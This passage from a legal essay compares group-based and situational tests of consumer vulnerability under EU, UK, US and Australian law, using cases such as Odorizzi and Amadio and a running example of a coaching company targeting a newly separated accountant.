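Her closed list is broad, however. Under infirmity she includes pregnancy, addiction, ignorance of foreign languages and lack of internet access. Under credulity she includes parents of newborns, owners of sick pets, people whose boiler has broken down in winter and the unemployed, whom she had earlier excluded. She also mentions periods of divorce or separation. The accountant, who fits none of the three words in their everyday sense, might therefore count as credulous for a few months. If so, the dispute with the Commission is mostly about which category a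 judge must use.

### The case for labels

Defenders of naming vulnerable groups argue first that it makes the law predictable. Traders can be fined for unfair practices, so in fairness they should be able to know beforehand which practices are unfair. A toy maker knows that children watch its adverts, so it can brief its designers, have a lawyer check the script and expect the advert to be judged much the same way in Lisbon as in Prague. Ondrejová expects the Commission's open list to produce less certainty and less consistent results across borders. More generally, according to a post on the Oxford Law Blogs, "overly individualized" law may gain precision but lose certainty.

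Labels also make proof easier. The lawyers in the barrister's case needed seven expert documents to decide what one man could understand. Under the UCPD, by contrast, the imagined consumer's reaction is a question of law. A Prague regional court noted in 2015 that there can be no direct evidence of a practice's influence on someone who does not exist. Judges infer that influence from the form of the practice and from common knowledge about consumers, with any evidence about real customers as support. This works well for children, about whom judges know a good deal, but there is less common knowledge about people who separated three weeks ago.

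Another advantage of naming groups is that no one has to inspect individuals. A cereal company can avoid exploiting children without knowing which of its customers are children. A company that had to avoid exploiting grief or marital trouble might have to find out who is grieving or separating, and a law meant to protect people from profiling would then give sellers a reason to do more of it. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a think tank funded by member companies, attacks the planned EU rules in *The DFA Vulnerability Paradox: Redundant Rules, Real Privacy Costs* (2026). It argues that existing EU law already has a mature framework based on recognised characteristics, including special protection for children's data.

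The privacy argument is strong for a shop or a newspaper advert but much weaker for the coaching company, whose software had already inferred the accountant's separation. A rule against using that inference would not require the company to collect any more information.

Defenders also want to give priority to people with lasting needs. Ondrejová reads the word "particularly" in Article 5(3) as a threshold. Every consumer is vulnerable at times, and only those who are unusually vulnerable deserve a special standard. An enforcement authority also has a limited budget. If it must treat the accountant's poor judgement, which will probably be back to normal by summer, as the same kind of problem as dementia, which is progressive, it may end up spending most of its time on whichever group complains most. People with dementia are unlikely to be that group.

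This argument is most widely accepted for minors. *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026), a paper on the future DFA by the Brussels think tank CERRE, suggests extending the UCPD's treatment of minors as potentially vulnerable consumers to consumer law in general.

### Objections to labels

The UCPD does not define a child or set an age at which someone becomes old. Age is also a crude guide to vulnerability. Kaprou observes that teenagers can be quite sophisticated consumers in some markets and more vulnerable in others, such as financial services, and that the position of older people is similarly complicated.

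Two features of Article 5(3) weaken this objection. First, the group has to be vulnerable to the particular practice or product, so a court can treat 16-year-olds as vulnerable to loan adverts but not to adverts for trainers. Second, the group's exact boundaries matter less than in contract law, where a buyer's refund can depend on her exact age. If an authority stops a campaign because it exploits 17-year-olds, the 19-year-olds who saw it benefit as well.

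Kaprou concludes that the standard cannot include vulnerability caused by a temporary circumstance. That excludes much of what marketers can now exploit. In *The Perfect Match*, Helberger, Zuiderveen Borgesius and Reyna (2017) mention that companies could calculate the best time of day to advertise beauty products, which they give as the morning. People who are more susceptible to these advertisements in the morning would not be considered infirm or an identifiable group.

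Defenders can reply that other rules cover some of these cases. Article 9(c) deals with the exploitation of grave misfortunes, and the Court of Justice accepted in *Compass Banca* (2024) that biases can affect even the average consumer. Judges can also interpret the labels broadly, as the Czech court did for mourners. But each broad interpretation makes the law less predictable, and defenders wanted labels for their predictability. Mourners are also an easy case, because a funeral director always knows that the customer is bereaved.

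**Stigma.** Article 5(3) groups people in their seventies, or people who use wheelchairs, with the credulous. Many would find that insulting, and a trader who takes the label seriously may start to treat competent customers as if they could not decide for themselves. The practical harm is smaller than under guardianship or a capacity test, because customers keep all their rights and don't have to accept the label to benefit. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the DFA as proposed would replace "infirmity" with "disability". That would remove part of the offence but not the association with credulity.

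Credulity is a vaguer category than age or illness, which exist before anyone sees an advert. On the reading that Ondrejová describes, a group is credulous if it more readily believes certain claims, for whatever reason. This is nearly circular, because the group then consists of whoever the claim would convince. The Commission gives the example of a rogue trader who offers a winning lottery ticket on a public website, knowing that it will attract only gullible people, such as those in debt. Their debts explain why they are vulnerable, so calling them credulous adds little.

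Ondrejová tries to limit the term by requiring an objective reason for the trust. A well-educated person who is simply very trusting does not qualify. A student may be credulous towards a lecturer who falsely says that nobody can pass the exam without a certain teaching aid, and a clever, experienced pet owner may be credulous towards the vet when the animal is seriously ill. These results are sensible, but they depend entirely on the relationship and the moment, so they come from the situational approach, even though they are labelled as credulity.

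Article 5(3) is little used in practice. Several of the legal authorities that Ondrejová cites concern other laws or predate the UCPD, including an Italian decision of 1995 about people in pain. One explanation is that the conditions are hard to meet together, especially "only" and "clearly identifiable". Another is that enforcers seldom need Article 5(3). Article 5(2)(b) is easier to use where the trader aims at the group. The blacklist also covers most textbook cases of exploiting sick, frightened or gullible people, because it bans false claims to cure illness, materially inaccurate claims about risks to a family's safety, and claims that a product helps people win games of chance.

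Article 5(3) may be useful even if it is rarely used, since advertisers may avoid the practices it forbids. But the cases that only Article 5(3) covers are those like the memory app, where the claim is literally true, the audience is general and the harm falls on a minority the trader did not target. An authority must notice such a campaign before it can act, and most people who see the advert will have no reason to complain.

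## The case for judging vulnerability by the decision and its circumstances

Childhood and dementia last for years, but a seller may be able to exploit a weakness that lasts only a morning. In 2013 the marketing firm PHD published a study claiming that American women tend to feel less attractive on Monday mornings. The firm called these their "prime vulnerability moments" and advised companies to advertise to them then, which caused outrage. Tseng points out in *Making Vulnerability* that people don't usually think of women on Monday mornings as a vulnerable group. The women's characteristics are the same by the afternoon, so anyone who finds the advice exploitative has to say that their vulnerability depended on the time.

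Supporters of the situational approach start from cases like this. They want the law to look at the particular decision, the person's state at the time, and what the seller knew and controlled. They took most of their ideas from marketing research and medical ethics, where scholars were unhappy with lists of vulnerable groups for their own reasons.

### From groups to states and layers

The marketing scholars Baker, Gentry and Rittenburg set out an early version of this view in 2005. They regarded consumer vulnerability as a state that a person can be in for a time, caused by internal and external factors. In Strycharz and Duivenvoorde's summary, the internal factors include characteristics such as skills or literacy, and states such as motivation or stress. The external factors include a lack of access to goods and services, and the surroundings in which a person buys, such as a shop's layout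 or a website's design.

A label usually picks out a lasting characteristic, which is only one item on that list. Others, such as stress, can come and go within a day. The seller also controls one of the factors, because it designs the shop, so on this account a seller can make a customer vulnerable. The European Parliament's consumer committee held a similar view in 2012. It wanted to protect people in "temporary powerlessness" caused by a gap between their own state and characteristics and their external environment (Cohen, 2023, *Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence*).

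In medical research, ethics committees gave extra protection to groups they considered vulnerable, and critics complained that the list had grown until nearly everyone was on it. The label could also harm people, because a committee that treats everyone with a mental illness as vulnerable may exclude them all from research, including those who have no particular vulnerability. Doctors then learn less about the whole group, according to *Shared decision making in mental health*.

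In 2009 the bioethicist Florencia Luna proposed thinking of vulnerability in layers instead of labels. *Vulnerability in the Context of Migration* quotes her complaint that a "mere label" does not help anyone understand the lives of the people it covers, and repeats one of her examples. A woman is not vulnerable simply because she is a woman, but she becomes vulnerable if she lives in a country that limits women's reproductive rights. If she is also poor and illiterate, she is more vulnerable than a rich, educated woman under the same law.

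*Investigating assumptions of vulnerability* explains that, on Luna's view, layers of vulnerability can overlap, and a person can acquire or lose them one at a time. *Situational vulnerability within mental healthcare* describes each layer as a disposition, meaning a tendency to come to harm that has no effect until something triggers it. A layer often suggests its own remedy, whereas labelling someone vulnerable gives the seller only a general instruction to be careful. If a buyer reads the language of a contract badly, for example, a translation removes that layer and leaves any others in place.

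Luna distrusted fixed categories of vulnerability because a committee with a list may simply tick them off. Catriona Mackenzie, Wendy Rogers and Susan Dodds nevertheless proposed three. *Inherent* vulnerability comes from having a body and needing other people, so everyone has some, though illness or extreme age can add to it. *Situational* vulnerability comes from circumstances. *Pathogenic* vulnerability is an especially troubling kind of situational vulnerability, and *Supporting the development of critical data literacies in higher education* notes that help can cause it. For example, a woman may be given a carer because she is vulnerable, and the carer may then exploit her. Similarly, a bank might flag recently bereaved customers so that its staff treat them gently, and then let the sales team use the flag.

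Mackenzie, Rogers and Dodds accept that inherent and situational vulnerability are not sharply separate. They also distinguish potential vulnerability from vulnerability that has taken effect. Zardiashvili illustrates the distinction with a lump of sugar, which is always soluble but dissolves only in water. Similarly, a person alone in a dark room without a phone could in principle be manipulated, but nobody is manipulating them.

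### Zard's framework for commercial decisions

Lex Zard adapted these ideas to selling, briefly in an article and more fully in a doctoral thesis published under the name Zardiashvili. Philosophers, doctors and political theorists use "vulnerability" for such different problems that a general definition is hard to find, so Zard limits the concept to people's decisions, particularly in commercial relationships. In this narrower sense, a person is vulnerable if somebody could exploit a weakness in how they make decisions.

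The framework begins with what a seller can exploit. People decide by combining beliefs, desires and emotions, and each can go wrong. Nobody has all the information, so a seller can supply a false belief. People also want several things at once and have to rank them. In the thesis, a university teacher who secretly hopes that a colleague will miss a writing goal suggests coffee outside, exploiting the colleague's love of sunshine. When the colleague begins to regret leaving the desk, the teacher sulks about personal troubles to exploit the colleague's sympathy.

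Cognitive biases, the errors that come from mental shortcuts people use to save effort, are another weakness. Besides anchoring, the thesis mentions the framing effect, in which people decide differently when the same information is worded differently, and social proof, in which people think something is right because others do it. The setting also affects what people do. Cafeteria customers tend to take the food that is easiest to reach, and men in many Dutch public toilets aim at a picture of a fly without thinking about why it is there.

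Zard then asks where a person's vulnerability comes from, and gives three sources:

- **Intrinsic** vulnerability comes from the person. Everyone has a baseline amount, and traits such as being very young or having obsessive-compulsive disorder can add to it. Some traits, such as introversion, matter only if something in the situation or the message triggers them.
- **Situational** vulnerability comes from circumstances. These include earthquakes and riots, and also private events such as divorce, bereavement, job loss or becoming a parent.
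- **Relational** vulnerability comes from an unequal relationship with the person doing the influencing. The thesis gives as examples teacher and student, employer and employee, carer and patient, and business and consumer.

Zard's relational source of vulnerability is an unequal relationship, which adds a layer of vulnerability even if the stronger party behaves well. Pathogenic vulnerability is one bad result that such a relationship may have.

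Finally, Zard counts the layers to determine the level of vulnerability. The baseline layer alone is ordinary vulnerability, two layers make a person vulnerable, three give heightened vulnerability, and four or more give extreme vulnerability.

These levels determine how manipulative a practice is, which is a matter of degree even though manipulation itself either happens or does not. A practice counts as manipulative only if it is targeted and partly hidden, and its level then indicates how likely it is to exploit a weakness in how the target decides. The seller need not have aimed at a weakness, but closer tailoring makes the practice more likely to exploit one. The thesis grades open and hidden influence as follows.

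| Level of vulnerability | Layers, including the baseline | Open influence | Hidden influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | One | Persuasive | Manipulative |
| Vulnerable | Two | Highly persuasive | Highly manipulative |
| Heightened | Three | Coercive | Extremely manipulative |
| Extreme | Four or more | Highly coercive | Extremely manipulative |

The thesis illustrates the table with someone trying to get a friend to drink. Asking the friend out for a drink is persuasion. If the friend has said they want to stop drinking and cannot be near a vodka martini, putting one in front of them is coercion, because they can see what is going on but can't easily resist. If the person knows that the friend associates drinking with jazz, quietly putting some on while sipping a martini is extremely manipulative.

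### One car and two buyers

The thesis's example of a teacher who uses anchoring to sell a car shows how the grades work offline. Suppose the teacher asks €6,000 for a car worth €4,000 and lets the buyer bring the price down to €4,800. The first buyer, a neighbour in no hurry, has only the baseline vulnerability that everyone has, so the trick is manipulative, but only to the lowest degree.

The second buyer is one of the teacher's own students. Her old car broke down on Tuesday, and on Monday she starts a job 40 kilometres away that she cannot reach by bus. Her deadline adds a situational layer, and her dependence on the teacher for marks adds a relational one. With the baseline, that makes three layers, or heightened vulnerability, so the same trick at the same price is now extremely manipulative. She belongs to no named group, and neither does the neighbour. (The UCPD would not cover either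 sale, because the teacher is not a trader.)

Now suppose the teacher tells the student that the car is worth €4,000 but that she must pay €4,800 because she needs it by Monday. The teacher no longer hides anything important, so the sale is not manipulative, but Zard's framework would class it as coercive. The student pays the same amount either way, so the framework is better at describing how the teacher influenced her than how badly off she ended up.

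### Why group membership is only one layer

The argument for the situational approach begins with two faults in group labels, which include people who are not vulnerable to the practice in question and leave out people who are. *Vulnerability, ageism, and health* makes the first point about old age. Illness is more common among old people, but people age so differently that a statistic about the group does not show how vulnerable a particular 80-year-old is.

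Tseng compares two pregnant people to show how people under the same label can differ. One is in the top tenth of household income, and the other is a teenager in the bottom tenth who lives in a US state that criminalises abortion. Both have needs that come with pregnancy, but the teenager also depends on the state's decisions about abortion and public health insurance, a difference that a label for pregnant people would not capture.

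Defenders of labels can reply that Article 5(3) already requires the group to be vulnerable to the particular practice or product. That requirement helps with some of the people whom a label wrongly includes, but it does much less for those whom the label leaves out, because a court still has to begin with a group and then consider its average member. To cover the student with the broken-down car, the court would have to define a group such as "people who urgently need a car and are buying from their teacher", which just describes her circumstances as if they were a group.

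On this view, group membership still matters, but a court should not consider it alone. In Zard's framework, being a child is still a layer of vulnerability, and it may be a large one.

### Why the seller's knowledge and power matter

People are always vulnerable to something in particular. A taxi firm can exploit a man's nearly flat phone battery only if it knows about it, for example because its app can read the battery level. Strycharz and Duivenvoorde think that, under current EU law, charging more to someone in a hurry is probably not an aggressive practice in itself, but that a pop-up telling the man his battery is low and he must book immediately might be. A test that examined only the man's condition would not distinguish the two cases, because his battery is equally flat in both.

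Including the seller's knowledge in the test also makes it fairer to sellers. A newsagent who sells a magazine to a grieving customer has done nothing wrong, and a rule that depended only on the customer's grief would put every shop at risk of liability. English contract law has long protected sellers who had no reason to know of a buyer's mental incapacity. Under Zard's definition, though, a seller cannot avoid responsibility by choosing not to think about how its methods work.

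The test should also consider power. People cannot predict exactly what others will think or do, so they have to trust them. In Zard's view, they are most exposed when the other side has authority or sets the rules of the interaction. An online seller designs the page, chooses what each customer sees and records the response. The customer usually does not know what the seller has recorded.

The drawback of this step is that a seller's knowledge is harder to prove than a buyer's age, especially if that knowledge is a score in a system that no employee has looked at.

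### Why the decision is the right unit

A person can judge one purchase badly and another well on the same day. The accountant who bought the coaching course at 12.40 on a Thursday night could presumably have spotted a bad deal on office furniture that Friday. English courts already judge mental capacity decision by decision, for similar reasons. A finding about one decision does not affect the person's right to make others or label them permanently.

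Looking at the decision also means judging by the person's own standard. The colleague who went out for coffee had ranked the writing goal above the sunshine, and the teacher's trick was wrong by that ranking. Zard calls this ranking a second-order preference, a preference about which of one's desires to act on. A court would then only have to decide whether the seller had bypassed what the accountant herself wanted, without deciding whether coaching courses are good value.

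This is hard to apply in practice, though attractive in theory, because a court cannot see how a consumer ranked her desires in the past. Her later regret is weak evidence, since people also regret purchases that nobody pushed them into. Zard argues in a thesis that uncertainty about how a decision came about is part of being manipulated. That may be true, but it gives a judge little help in deciding a case.

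Judging each decision separately also works poorly when harm builds up slowly. If an app gets a customer to spend €3 on 400 occasions, each decision may look minor, and a regulator who examined them one at a time could easily miss the €1,200 total.

### What the levels cannot yet do

Zard acknowledges in the article that defending this view of vulnerability needs "a more rigorous argumentation", which is left to other work. The thesis describes the levels in more detail but also calls for more research on how to separate the sources. Neither work judges whether manipulation is wrong, and the thesis covers its harms in a separate chapter. So the law should not necessarily ban a practice just because it is extremely manipulative on this scale. The thesis accepts, for example, that manipulating a friend into having a drink may sometimes be justified.

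The levels have no measured thresholds, and Zard offers no experiment showing that a buyer with three layers gives in more often than a buyer with two, or by how much. Every layer also counts equally. A man with severe dementia who buys the accountant's coaching course in an ordinary shop at noon has three layers, which are the baseline, the dementia and the unequal relationship between business and consumer, so he has heightened vulnerability. The accountant has the baseline, the same unequal relationship and the separation. If her tiredness after midnight also counts, she has four layers and would rank above him, in the extreme category. No sensible judge would accept that ranking. The judge would have to give the layers different weights, and the framework gives no guidance on how.

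Layers may also offset one another, although the scale only goes up. Someone who has just lost a job may be desperate for a quick way to earn money but also check prices more carefully than before.

The sources also overlap. Zard says that the boundaries between them need not be exact, and gives systemic racism as an example of a circumstance that can feel like an inescapable part of a person's life. The overlap matters if a judge has to add the sources up, but not if the judge only uses them as a reminder of what to look for. The accountant may have been awake at 12.40 because of her separation. Her tiredness and the separation could then be one layer or two, and her level depends on which.

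The most serious problem is that the list of unequal relationships includes the one between business and consumer. If that relationship always adds a layer, every consumer dealing with a business has at least two layers, and nobody is at the ordinary level. The framework would then start from nearly the same assumption as the digital vulnerability view, which holds that every online consumer is vulnerable. One solution would be to count the relationship only where the seller has some special power over the buyer, for example because the buyer depends on the seller or the seller knows private things about the buyer. The accountant would still have that layer, because the company's software had inferred her separation. The man buying in the shop would not, which is another reason why layers need weights.

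Strong likings cause a similar difficulty. In one version of the drinking example, a fondness for martinis counts as a layer because the friend would prefer not to drink that day. If every strong liking counted, an advert for running shoes shown to a keen runner would always be aimed at a vulnerable person. The condition that the friend would prefer not to drink prevents that result, but an advertiser will rarely know what its customers would prefer not to want.

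These are good reasons not to use the levels as a scoring system. They are weaker objections to the underlying idea, because a court can consider traits, circumstances and the relationship together without turning them into a number.

### Whether a better definition is enough

Strycharz and Duivenvoorde, who wrote three years before Zard, accept that vulnerability can be individual, contextual and temporary. They apply Baker, Gentry and Rittenburg's factors to personalised marketing and find that it can exploit both internal and external ones. Sellers can use personality traits or passing moods, and they can use outside events, as when critics accused Uber of raising fares during severe weather and safety emergencies. But Strycharz and Duivenvoorde doubt that EU law can solve the problem with a better definition of vulnerability in Article 5(3), because individual targeting is too varied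 and a court would still have to decide whose reaction to imagine.

The Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets has tried to deal with this last point by taking the view that a single consumer can be the "target group" if marketing is personalised for them. Strycharz and Duivenvoorde doubt that this fits the directive, which speaks of a group. They would prefer a new clause prohibiting personalised marketing designed to exploit the vulnerabilities of one or more consumers, without reference to an imagined consumer. They would also make companies disclose whom each message targeted and on what basis, so that an authority would have this information.

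Their clause works better than Zard's scale when the seller's software is wrong. Suppose the software had labelled the accountant as recently separated when she was happily married and had only been looking for a flat for her sister. Without the situational layer from a separation, the midnight advert would have been less likely to exploit her, so it would get a lower grade on the scale. But the company would have behaved in the same way, and their clause would still cover it because it concerns what the marketing was designed to do. Such mistakes do happen, and Tseng reports that Facebook once tagged 65,000 users in Russia as interested in treason.

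Cohen criticises the 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act for protecting certain groups on the assumption that everyone else could look after themselves. A machine-learning system can find weaknesses specific to one person, which no legislator could have listed. Cohen therefore wants laws to recognise that vulnerability can result from a person's interaction with an AI system or with an environment that the system shapes.

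Personalisation also removes a protection that shoppers get from one another. Everyone sees a price of $9.99, journalists write about the trick, and many people learn to allow for it. If a seller shows an advert to only one person at one moment, that person can't discuss it with others who have seen it. This is a good reason to take the seller's methods into account, even when the buyer has no unusual weakness.

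Cohen also sees a danger in judging everything from the individual's position. For messages that people do not consciously notice, Cohen warns that a subjective standard could make someone liable for a lapse of attention that they did nothing to cause. Cohen would therefore limit the rules to AI meant to change a person's behaviour by using individual weaknesses inferred from profiling. The rules would not cover general sales tricks, or tools that people choose for their own purposes, such as an app for drinking less, provided they know its methods and agree to them.

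That limit would cover the coaching company but not the teacher's car. It would also exclude a roofer who reads the death notices and calls on widows the following week, unless another rule applied to him. The limit is reasonable for a law about AI but too narrow for a general account of vulnerable consumers.

Tseng's criticism goes further, because it implies that judging vulnerability by the decision starts too late. Tseng accepts Luna's layers and adds that other people can create them, which Tseng calls "imposed vulnerability". The argument relies on the feminist idea of relational autonomy, that people become able to make their own choices through their relationships with others. Some dependence is therefore normal and useful, but too much undermines the ability to choose. In Tseng's view, online platforms create too much dependence by deciding what counts as data about a person and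 which options that person sees.

Facebook placed people in interest categories based on what they clicked. Drug advertisers used the category "oxygen" to reach people who might have a chronic lung disease, and another advertiser used "extreme weight loss" to show teenagers a woman in a bikini and ask if they were "summer ready". A test based only on a teenager's decision to buy something would leave out how she came to be in that category and what else she might have seen.

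Tseng admits that it is hard to say where useful dependence ends and imposed vulnerability begins. A platform may connect gay teenagers who have unsupportive parents with people who will help them, while its categories let advertisers send them hostile material. Tseng proposes using the US Federal Trade Commission's power to act against unfair practices, but a practice must cause substantial injury to count as unfair, and the agency rarely counts emotional or intangible harm. An argument based on imposed vulnerability alone is "unlikely to get off the ground", so Tseng relies instead on injuries that are easier to value in money, such as the time and money people spend looking for what they actually wanted.

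## Laws that already take account of circumstances

Long before scholars wrote about layers of vulnerability, judges were cancelling agreements because of when and how people had signed them. In *Moore v Moore*, a nineteenth-century California case, four relatives of a man who had been shot dead persuaded his pregnant widow to sign over her whole share of his estate to his children from an earlier marriage. She signed three or four days after his death, and a day or two after his funeral. The court found undue influence and relied heavily on the timing. The transfer could have waited for weeks, and the judges could find no reason for the hurry except that she was more likely to agree while still in shock.

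Undue influence and unconscionable dealing are the two main contract doctrines that work this way.

### Undue influence: the tired teacher

Modern students mostly know the quotation from *Moore* through Fleming's opinion in *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* (1966), a California appeal judgment. In June 1964 police arrested Donald Odorizzi, an elementary school teacher, on charges of homosexual activity, and he signed his resignation the next day. According to his complaint, he had just been questioned, booked and released on bail, and had not slept for 40 hours, when the superintendent and the principal came to his apartment. They told him that they had his best interests at heart and that there was no time to see a lawyer. They said the district would dismiss him and publicise the arrest if he did not resign at once, but that he could probably still teach elsewhere if he did. A court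 dismissed the charges in July, and in September the district refused to take him back.

Most of his legal arguments failed. The threat to start dismissal proceedings was not duress, because the officials had a legal right, and even a duty, to start them. The fraud claim failed because he had not alleged that the officials knew they were saying anything false. The exception was undue influence, which Fleming describes as persuasion that "overcomes the will without convincing the judgment" and divides into two elements.

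The first is that the weaker person was unduly susceptible. Fleming describes degrees of weakness of mind, from people who understand nothing, to people who lack the capacity to contract, to people with a "still lesser weakness", which can be brief and need not disable them. Age, physical condition or emotional anguish can cause this lesser weakness, alone or together, as can exhaustion.

The second element is excessive pressure. Fleming lists seven signs of it and says that several usually occur together:

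- the discussion takes place at an unusual or inappropriate time
- the parties complete the deal in an unusual place
- the stronger side insists on finishing at once
- it puts extreme emphasis on what will go wrong if the other person delays
- it sends several persuaders to work on one person
- the weaker person has no adviser present
- the stronger side says there is no time to consult one

In one case Fleming uses as an illustration, a Michigan estate agent arrived at a landowner's house at one in the morning with four other people and a commission agreement. She protested at being woken and asked to wait until the next day. He told her that the airport scheme on which the sale depended would collapse unless she signed immediately. The Michigan court held the agreement invalid. In another case, an insurer's or defendant's agent spent two hours beside the hospital bed of an injured woman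 in a plaster cast until, to end the conversation, she signed away her claims.

The more susceptible a person is, the less pressure it takes to make a contest unfair. Fleming thinks the contest is equally unfair whether ordinary force meets an unusually weak person or extraordinary force meets a normal one. Judges were therefore already considering the person's state together with the other side's conduct, as Zard proposes, but without counting layers.

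Fleming also describes how the school district could have acted properly. The superintendent could have called Odorizzi to the office a day or two later, explained the charges the district meant to file, mentioned resignation as an alternative, and told him to see a lawyer and sleep on it. Odorizzi would have faced the same choice in mostly the same personal circumstances, so a seller can learn from the passage what to change.

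The doctrine does not let buyers undo a purchase merely because the seller was persuasive. A woman who buys a dress on impulse because the saleswoman used all her wiles cannot return it on this ground, and neither can a man who buys desert land because the seller spoke glowingly of the next Palm Springs. The court decided only that Odorizzi had a case to argue, and expressed no opinion on whether the officials had overcome his will.

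The accountant could probably show some susceptibility, since she had recently separated and was awake after midnight. Pressure would be harder to show. The hour was unusual and she had no adviser, but nobody woke her, and the chatbot neither rushed her nor warned her against waiting. *Moore* is her best precedent, because the judges there wanted to know why the family had picked that day. If the coaching company's only answer was that messages after midnight sell well to people with her search history, a judge might be suspicious, though she would need the company's records to find out its reason. This form of undue influence also fits the philosophers' hidden influence poorly, because it depends on pressure, which people usually feel at the time, and hidden influence may not feel like pressure at all.

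### Unconscionable dealing: what the bank knew

Unconscionable dealing fits her case better, because it can apply even to a person who made up her own mind. It depends on whether the stronger party took unfair advantage of the position she was in.

The leading Australian case is *Commercial Bank of Australia v Amadio* (1983). *Unconscionability*, a speech published by the Federal Court of Australia, describes Mr and Mrs Amadio as Italian immigrants in their seventies with limited English and little formal education. Their son controlled a company that needed a larger overdraft. According to Australian Contract Law's *Commercial Bank of Australia v Amadio*, the bank manager went to the couple's home to have them sign a mortgage supporting the debt and did not explain the document. Legal Helpdesk Lawyers add that the bank knew the state of the son's finances but his parents did not, that nobody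 had advised them to get independent advice, and that they wrongly believed their liability was limited to $50,000. The business failed, and the bank moved to sell their property. A majority of the High Court set the transaction aside.

For a claim of this kind, the weaker party must have been at a special disadvantage, meaning one that seriously affected their ability to judge their own interests. A difference in bargaining power alone is not enough. The stronger party must also have known of the disadvantage, or known facts that would have alerted a reasonable person to it. If both are proved, the stronger party has to show that the bargain was fair, just and reasonable.

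None of the Amadios' difficulties was rare. Many people in their seventies can judge a mortgage well, as can many people with limited English. The Amadios were at a disadvantage because their age, limited English, trust in their son and lack of advice combined in a transaction that could lose them their property, so a list of protected groups would have been a poor guide to their case.

The requirement of knowledge can tempt lenders to avoid finding out about a borrower's circumstances. The High Court dealt with this in *Stubbings v Jams 2* (2022). Mr Stubbings had no regular income and wanted to buy another house. He borrowed through a law firm that arranged loans from its clients. The firm arranged loans only to companies, so a company with no assets took the loans and Stubbings guaranteed them with mortgages over his properties. The firm collected certificates stating that he had received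 legal and financial advice, and did not ask about his income. The court held that the lenders had acted unconscionably despite the certificates, because their solicitor understood well enough that Stubbings could not keep up the payments and was likely to lose his property.

This helps the accountant only partly. The company's managers could not protect themselves by never opening her profile. But in *Stubbings* a person had understood the danger, and quite possibly nobody at the coaching company ever did. Paying €1,900 for a course she understood is also much less alarming than losing a house, so the company might well persuade a court that the price was fair.

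### Article 9(c): exploiting a misfortune

The EU's UCPD contains a similar idea. Under Article 8, a practice is aggressive if the trader uses harassment, coercion or undue influence in a way that significantly impairs the average consumer's freedom of choice, or is likely to, and so leads to a decision the consumer would not otherwise have taken. Article 9 lists what a court must consider when deciding whether the trader used any of these methods, including timing, location and persistence. Under point (c), the court must also consider whether the trader knowingly exploited a specific misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgement" to influence the decision.

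Point (c) requires a specific misfortune, so general gullibility is not enough. The misfortune must also be grave, and EU Monitor gives a death or a serious illness as examples. The trader must actually be aware of it, which is stricter than the foreseeability test in Article 5(3). But the consumer need not belong to a particular group, because point (c) concerns "the consumer" and what has happened to that person.

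Point (c) is also only a factor to weigh. Exploiting a misfortune does not make a practice aggressive unless the trader has also harassed, coerced or unduly influenced the consumer, and undue influence requires pressure. A funeral director who tells a widower that a cheap coffin would shame the family clearly meets this test, because the director knows of the death, the death is a grave misfortune, and the remark puts pressure on the widower.

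The accountant's case is doubtful at several points. A judge could easily find that a marital separation impairs a person's judgement about a "fresh start". It is much less clear whether a company is "aware" of something that only its software has inferred, and the directive does not settle this. Even if the company is aware, a polite and accurate chatbot may have applied no pressure, which would also be a problem for her under *Odorizzi*. The same doubts would arise under the proposed Digital Fairness Act, which reuses the language of Article 9(c).

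### The UK's 2024 definition

The UK copied the UCPD into its own law in 2008 and is now free to change it. Parliament did so in the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024*, whose rules on unfair selling came into force on 6 April 2025. Under section 247, if a trader could reasonably be expected to foresee that a group of consumers is particularly vulnerable to a practice, the "average consumer" means an average member of that group. A group may be vulnerable because of, "among other things", their age, physical or mental health, credulity, or "the circumstances they are in".

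Ondrejová and the European Commission disagree about whether the EU list is closed. The Act's wording settles the question for Britain, where the list is open and includes circumstances. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's main consumer enforcement body, explains in its *Technical note* (2025) that Parliament also removed several of the old conditions.

| | UCPD | UK Act of 2024 |
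|---|---|---|
| Grounds for a group's vulnerability | Infirmity, age or credulity | Age, health, credulity, circumstances "among other things" |
| Group must be clearly identifiable | Yes | No |
| Practice must affect only that group | Yes | No |
| Trader could reasonably foresee the vulnerability | Yes | Yes |
| Allowance for obvious advertising exaggeration | Yes | No |
| Exploiting one person's misfortune | Must be grave, and the trader must be aware of it | Neither condition applies |

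The imaginary memory-training app would be easier to challenge in Britain. An authority would not have to show that the advert worked only on people with early dementia, and the company could not rely on the special allowance for exaggeration.

The last row concerns aggressive practices. Under section 228 of the Act, a court must consider whether a practice exploits "any vulnerability of a consumer", including the kinds listed in section 247. Section 247 and the EU rule both work through groups, which is a problem when software picks out one person. Section 228 avoids this problem because it refers to a single consumer. This makes it easier to take a person's circumstances into account, but the trader must still have used harassment, coercion or undue influence, and the definition of undue influence still requires pressure. The section therefore does not make it unlawful simply to sell to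 someone who is having a bad week.

The CMA's guidance for traders, *Unfair commercial practices* (2025), gives mourning, divorce and losing a job as examples of relevant circumstances. If an advert for training courses targeted people who had just been made redundant, the CMA would probably assess it from the viewpoint of somebody vulnerable because of the job loss. The accountant's coaching course is very close to that example. The CMA also accepts that personal characteristics and outside events can combine, which is the main point of layered vulnerability, and that a trader can hold a position of power because the consumer is in a vulnerable position. The point about power would help the accountant, since a seller who knows about a separation might gain power from that knowledge. However, this is the regulator's reading, and the CMA states that its guidance is no substitute for the law.

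As under the UCPD, her circumstances change only the viewpoint from which the practice is judged. The CMA would still have to show that the coaching company misled her, was aggressive or fell short of professional diligence, and that an average newly separated person was likely to take a different decision as a result. Professional diligence looks like the most promising ground, because it includes regard for the consumer's legitimate interests and the CMA treats it as a safety net for new practices. However, the Act's own rights of redress cover misleading actions and aggressive practices but not breaches of professional diligence, so the CMA might stop the campaign while she went on paying.

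Since April 2025 the CMA has been able to decide for itself that a practice is unfair, subject to appeal. Previously it had to persuade a court. It can fine a trader up to 10% of worldwide turnover, according to its guide *What businesses need to know about unfair commercial practices*. The guide also advises traders to set up processes for checking how their practices may affect different vulnerable groups, and to keep evidence of these processes. The judges in *Odorizzi*, by contrast, were assessing one person's circumstances after the event.

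### The FCA's approach: procedures before the sale

The judges in Odorizzi could look closely at one man's circumstances, including how long he had been awake and who said what in his apartment. But they heard the case after he had lost his job, and only because he was willing to sue. Someone who feels foolish about a €1,900 course will probably not sue. A regulator can help such people by requiring firms to prepare in advance for customers in difficulty.

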